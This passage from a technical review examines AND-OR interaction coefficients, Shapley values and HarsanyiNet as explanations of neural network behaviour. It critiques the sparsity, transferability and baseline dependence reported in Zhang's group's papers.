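The most convincing evidence comes from networks trained on corrupted data. When Li and Zhang randomised some of the training labels or added noise to the inputs, the dividends transferred less well from one input to another and their signs became less consistent. The inverse formula holds equally well for these networks, so the tests measure something that depends on what a network has learned.

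### AND-OR interactions

A dividend behaves like an AND, because it counts only when every member of its set is present. Dividends are therefore an inefficient way to describe redundancy. If any one of ten blue patches is enough to recognise the sky, all 1,023 non-empty sets of patches have a dividend of 1 or −1. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) therefore adds OR coefficients, which count when at least one member of the set is present.

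They split the value function into two parts:

v_and(S) = v(S)/2 + γ(S) and v_or(S) = v(S)/2 − γ(S).

The AND coefficients a(S) are the dividends of v_and. For non-empty S, the OR coefficients are

o(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v_or(N \ T),

where T runs over all subsets of S. For any choice of the numbers γ(S), the two kinds of coefficients together reproduce v exactly. The method chooses the γ(S) that minimise the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients, which favours explanations with few terms.

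Shapley values follow from these coefficients by equal division. In the game that is worth 1 when at least one member of S is present, each member has a Shapley value of 1/|S|, by the same argument as for a unanimity game. By linearity, therefore,

φ_i = Σ [a(S) + o(S)] / |S|,

where the sum runs over all sets S that contain i.

Two redundant features have three dividends, 1, 1 and −1. A single OR coefficient of 1 on the pair replaces all three, and each feature's Shapley value is still 1/2.

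The three-feature example also becomes simpler. Its only negative dividend is the −2 of {1,2}, and an OR term removes it:

| Term | Coefficient | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 2 | 2 | | |
| {1,2}, OR | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| {2,3}, AND | 2 | | 1 | 1 |
| {1,2,3}, AND | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The absolute values add up to 12, compared with 16 for the dividends. No choice of γ gives a smaller total, because the coefficients themselves must add up to v(N) = 12.

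However, more than one description can have the smallest total. For example, suppose two features in an additive game are worth 1 each and 2 together. A coefficient of 1 on each feature describes this game, and so does an AND coefficient of 1 plus an OR coefficient of 1 on the pair. Both descriptions have two terms and a total of 2, although the second consists entirely of interactions and the first has none. The Shapley values are the same for every γ, so we can't use them to decide which description is right.

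This ambiguity also appears in practice. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran the method twice on the same BERT language model and sentence, changing only the initial values of γ. The 100 largest coefficients from the two runs overlapped by only 21%. The sum being minimised is convex, so local minima can't explain the difference, although the paper says they do. The runs must have either reached different solutions with equal or nearly equal totals, or stopped before reaching the minimum.

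Their remedy is to explain several networks at once and favour coefficients that the networks share. This increases the overlap between networks, but the increase is weak evidence of shared concepts because the method searches for shared coefficients. It also makes the explanation of one network depend on which others are included.

### Tests on newer networks

*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) extends the theory to AND-OR coefficients and reduces the conditions to two. The average output must rise as more features become visible, and the size of each increase must change gradually. Under these conditions, at most B/(ηε) coefficients are larger than ε. B is the smallest total strength that can reproduce the average outputs to within ε when positive and negative coefficients of the same order and kind are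 allowed to cancel.

The factor η again measures cancellation. Zhang and colleagues measured averages of 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks, but they have not derived its distribution. If the full output is scaled to 1, B is at least about 1. With ε = 0.02 and η = 0.376, the bound is then at least about 130 coefficients.

Zhang and colleagues measured lower numbers in image classifiers, a network for three-dimensional shapes and language models with up to 14 billion parameters, using nine or ten features per input. The average number of large coefficients ranged from 10 to 79 across the models, out of 2,048 for ten features, and did not depend much on model size. The 100 largest coefficients reproduced the outputs for all masked inputs with an R² of about 0.997. This is good evidence that a short description exists for these features. For language models, however, the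 researchers selected meaningful phrases by hand and left the rest of the text visible, so the description does not cover the whole input.

The evidence that coefficients carry over is more mixed. A list of 100 sets covered 83.0% of the large coefficients for photographs of people with glasses and 68.7% for models of motorbikes. In a stricter test, Zhang and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of an image dataset. The networks shared over 70% of the effects of single features but only about 33% of the effects of sets of six features. Overall, they shared 42.7% of the positive effects and 31.6% of the negative ones, so less than half of the total effect came from shared coefficients.

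The orders of the coefficients change during training. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, found mostly medium orders in untrained networks and mostly low orders after early training. Higher orders returned as the networks began to overfit. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, concluded that the patterns that fail on new data are mainly of medium order.

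Random noise could explain the medium-order coefficients more simply. If the errors in the 1,024 values for ten features are independent, the total strength of the resulting dividends of order k is proportional to (10 choose k) × 2^(k/2), which peaks at order six. Medium-order coefficients may therefore reflect irregular outputs on masked inputs rather than complicated patterns the network has learned.

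The group has since applied its method to fine-tuning in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) and to the effects of rewording a prompt in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026). All the tests described so far in this section come from Zhang's group, so independent replications would be valuable.

Some results from other groups bear indirectly on the claim. In *Learning to Understand*, about 20 features required a few thousand dividends, which is a small fraction of the million possible sets but far too many for a person to read. The two neural networks in the OddSHAP benchmark also had substantial high-order interactions.

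### HarsanyiNet

The group has also built a network whose units compute dividends by design. In *HarsanyiNet*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) give each unit a fixed set R of features, called its receptive field. The unit's output may depend only on the features in R, and it must be zero if any of them is missing.

To achieve this, each unit takes a weighted sum of units in an earlier layer, multiplies it by zero if any of those units is zero, and replaces a negative result with zero. Its receptive field is the union of theirs. The network learns during training which earlier units each unit uses. Its output is a weighted sum of all the units, so each unit contributes to exactly one dividend, that of its receptive field. If unit u has output h_u, weight w_u and receptive field R_u, then

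φ_i = Σ w_u h_u / |R_u|,

where the sum runs over all units whose receptive field contains i. One run of the network therefore gives both the prediction and its exact Shapley values. For the three-feature example, five units with outputs 4, 2, 2, 2 and 6 would be enough. The unit for {1,2} would have a weight of −1 and the others a weight of 1, so feature 1 would get 4 − 2/2 + 6/3 = 5.

Chen and colleagues compared HarsanyiNet with ShapNet, an earlier design with the same aim, using root mean squared error. The deep version of ShapNet allows larger interactions but loses the guarantee of exact Shapley values.

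| Dataset | HarsanyiNet accuracy | HarsanyiNet Shapley error | Deep ShapNet accuracy | Deep ShapNet Shapley error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.16% | 0.00000012 | 93.85% | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 89.34% | 0.00000007 | 73.51% | 0.409 |
| Census income | 84.57% | 0.00000002 | 84.72% | 0.412 |
| Yeast proteins | 59.91% | 0.00000003 | 59.70% | 0.127 |
| TV news | 82.20% | 0.00000006 | 82.46% | 0.239 |

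HarsanyiNet computes Shapley values with only rounding errors. The shallow version of ShapNet is also exact, but it allows interactions among only a few features and reached 40% accuracy on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10. On the three tabular datasets, two fast approximations, DeepSHAP and FastSHAP, had errors between 0.27 and 1.31 when applied to the same HarsanyiNet.

The main limitation is that HarsanyiNet explains only its own predictions. Using it requires replacing the existing model, which may lower accuracy, since ordinary residual networks had already passed 93% on CIFAR-10 in 2015. Its Shapley values are exact only for a baseline of zeros. For images, the features are positions in an early layer of the network rather than pixels, and Chen and colleagues checked the errors using 12 of these positions at a time.

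### Baselines, noise and what a network computes

In an ordinary network, the dividends depend on what replaces the missing features. Suppose a model multiplies ten features, all equal to 1. If the baseline is 0 for every feature, the full set has a dividend of 1 and all other dividends are 0. If the baseline is 0.5, each of the 1,023 non-empty sets has a dividend of 1/1,024. The same model at the same input therefore has either one pattern or 1,023 equally strong ones, depending on the baseline.

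Zhang's group has used average values, zeros, the centre of a shape, mask tokens and trained values as baselines. Dividends were sparse with several of these, which is reassuring, but comparing baselines on the same inputs would be a better test. According to Ren, Gao and colleagues, the group has also used sparsity to choose baselines. Sparsity found with such a baseline is partly a result of that choice.

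Noise is a particular problem for large sets, since a dividend of order k combines 2^k values. The 2026 method allows an error of 2% of the typical output change on each masked input, which can change a fifth-order dividend by up to 64% of the output change and a tenth-order dividend by up to 20 times the output change. The group allows these errors because it does not consider small fluctuations to be patterns worth explaining. That is reasonable for a summary, but it means that high-order coefficients depend more on the preference for sparsity than on the data.

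The deepest disagreement is about whether a sparse description shows what a network computes internally. Zhang and colleagues argue that the dividends belong to the network as a whole rather than to particular neurons, and that they may be more fundamental than neurons because they carry over between models. However, the dividends depend only on the outputs v(S). A lookup table that stored the network's 1,024 outputs, one for each subset of ten features, would have the same dividends. Two networks that respond similarly to masked inputs must also have similar dividends, even if they work differently inside. HarsanyiNet is an exception because its units are known to compute the dividends.

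*Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) acknowledges that no theory ensures a match with human concepts. Zhang and colleagues also accept that AND-OR terms are not fully equivalent to the function the network computes and are not the only possible description of it. The parity function, for example, has a single Fourier coefficient but a dividend for every set. The evidence supports treating the coefficients as a compact summary of how a network responds to masking, but it does not establish that they are the network's concepts.

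The distinction matters when people use the coefficients to judge a model's reasoning. In *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), 16 legal experts and volunteers marked which phrases in criminal cases were relevant to a verdict. For four language models, more than half of the interaction effects relied on irrelevant or misleading phrases, even when the verdict was correct. In one case, Andy bit a man, and Bob then killed the man with a shovel. The phrase "with a shovel" had an AND coefficient of 0.93 for the verdict that Andy had committed assault.

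The paper concludes that the model confused the two men's actions. But the AND coefficient of a single phrase is computed from inputs in which the other nine selected phrases, including "bit" and "death", are hidden. The coefficient may show only that the model associates shovels with assault when it has little other information. Another test in the paper provides stronger evidence because the researchers changed the text itself. When they replaced a robbery victim's occupation, "a judge", with "a volunteer", the model's answer changed from "Robbery" to "Not mentioned".
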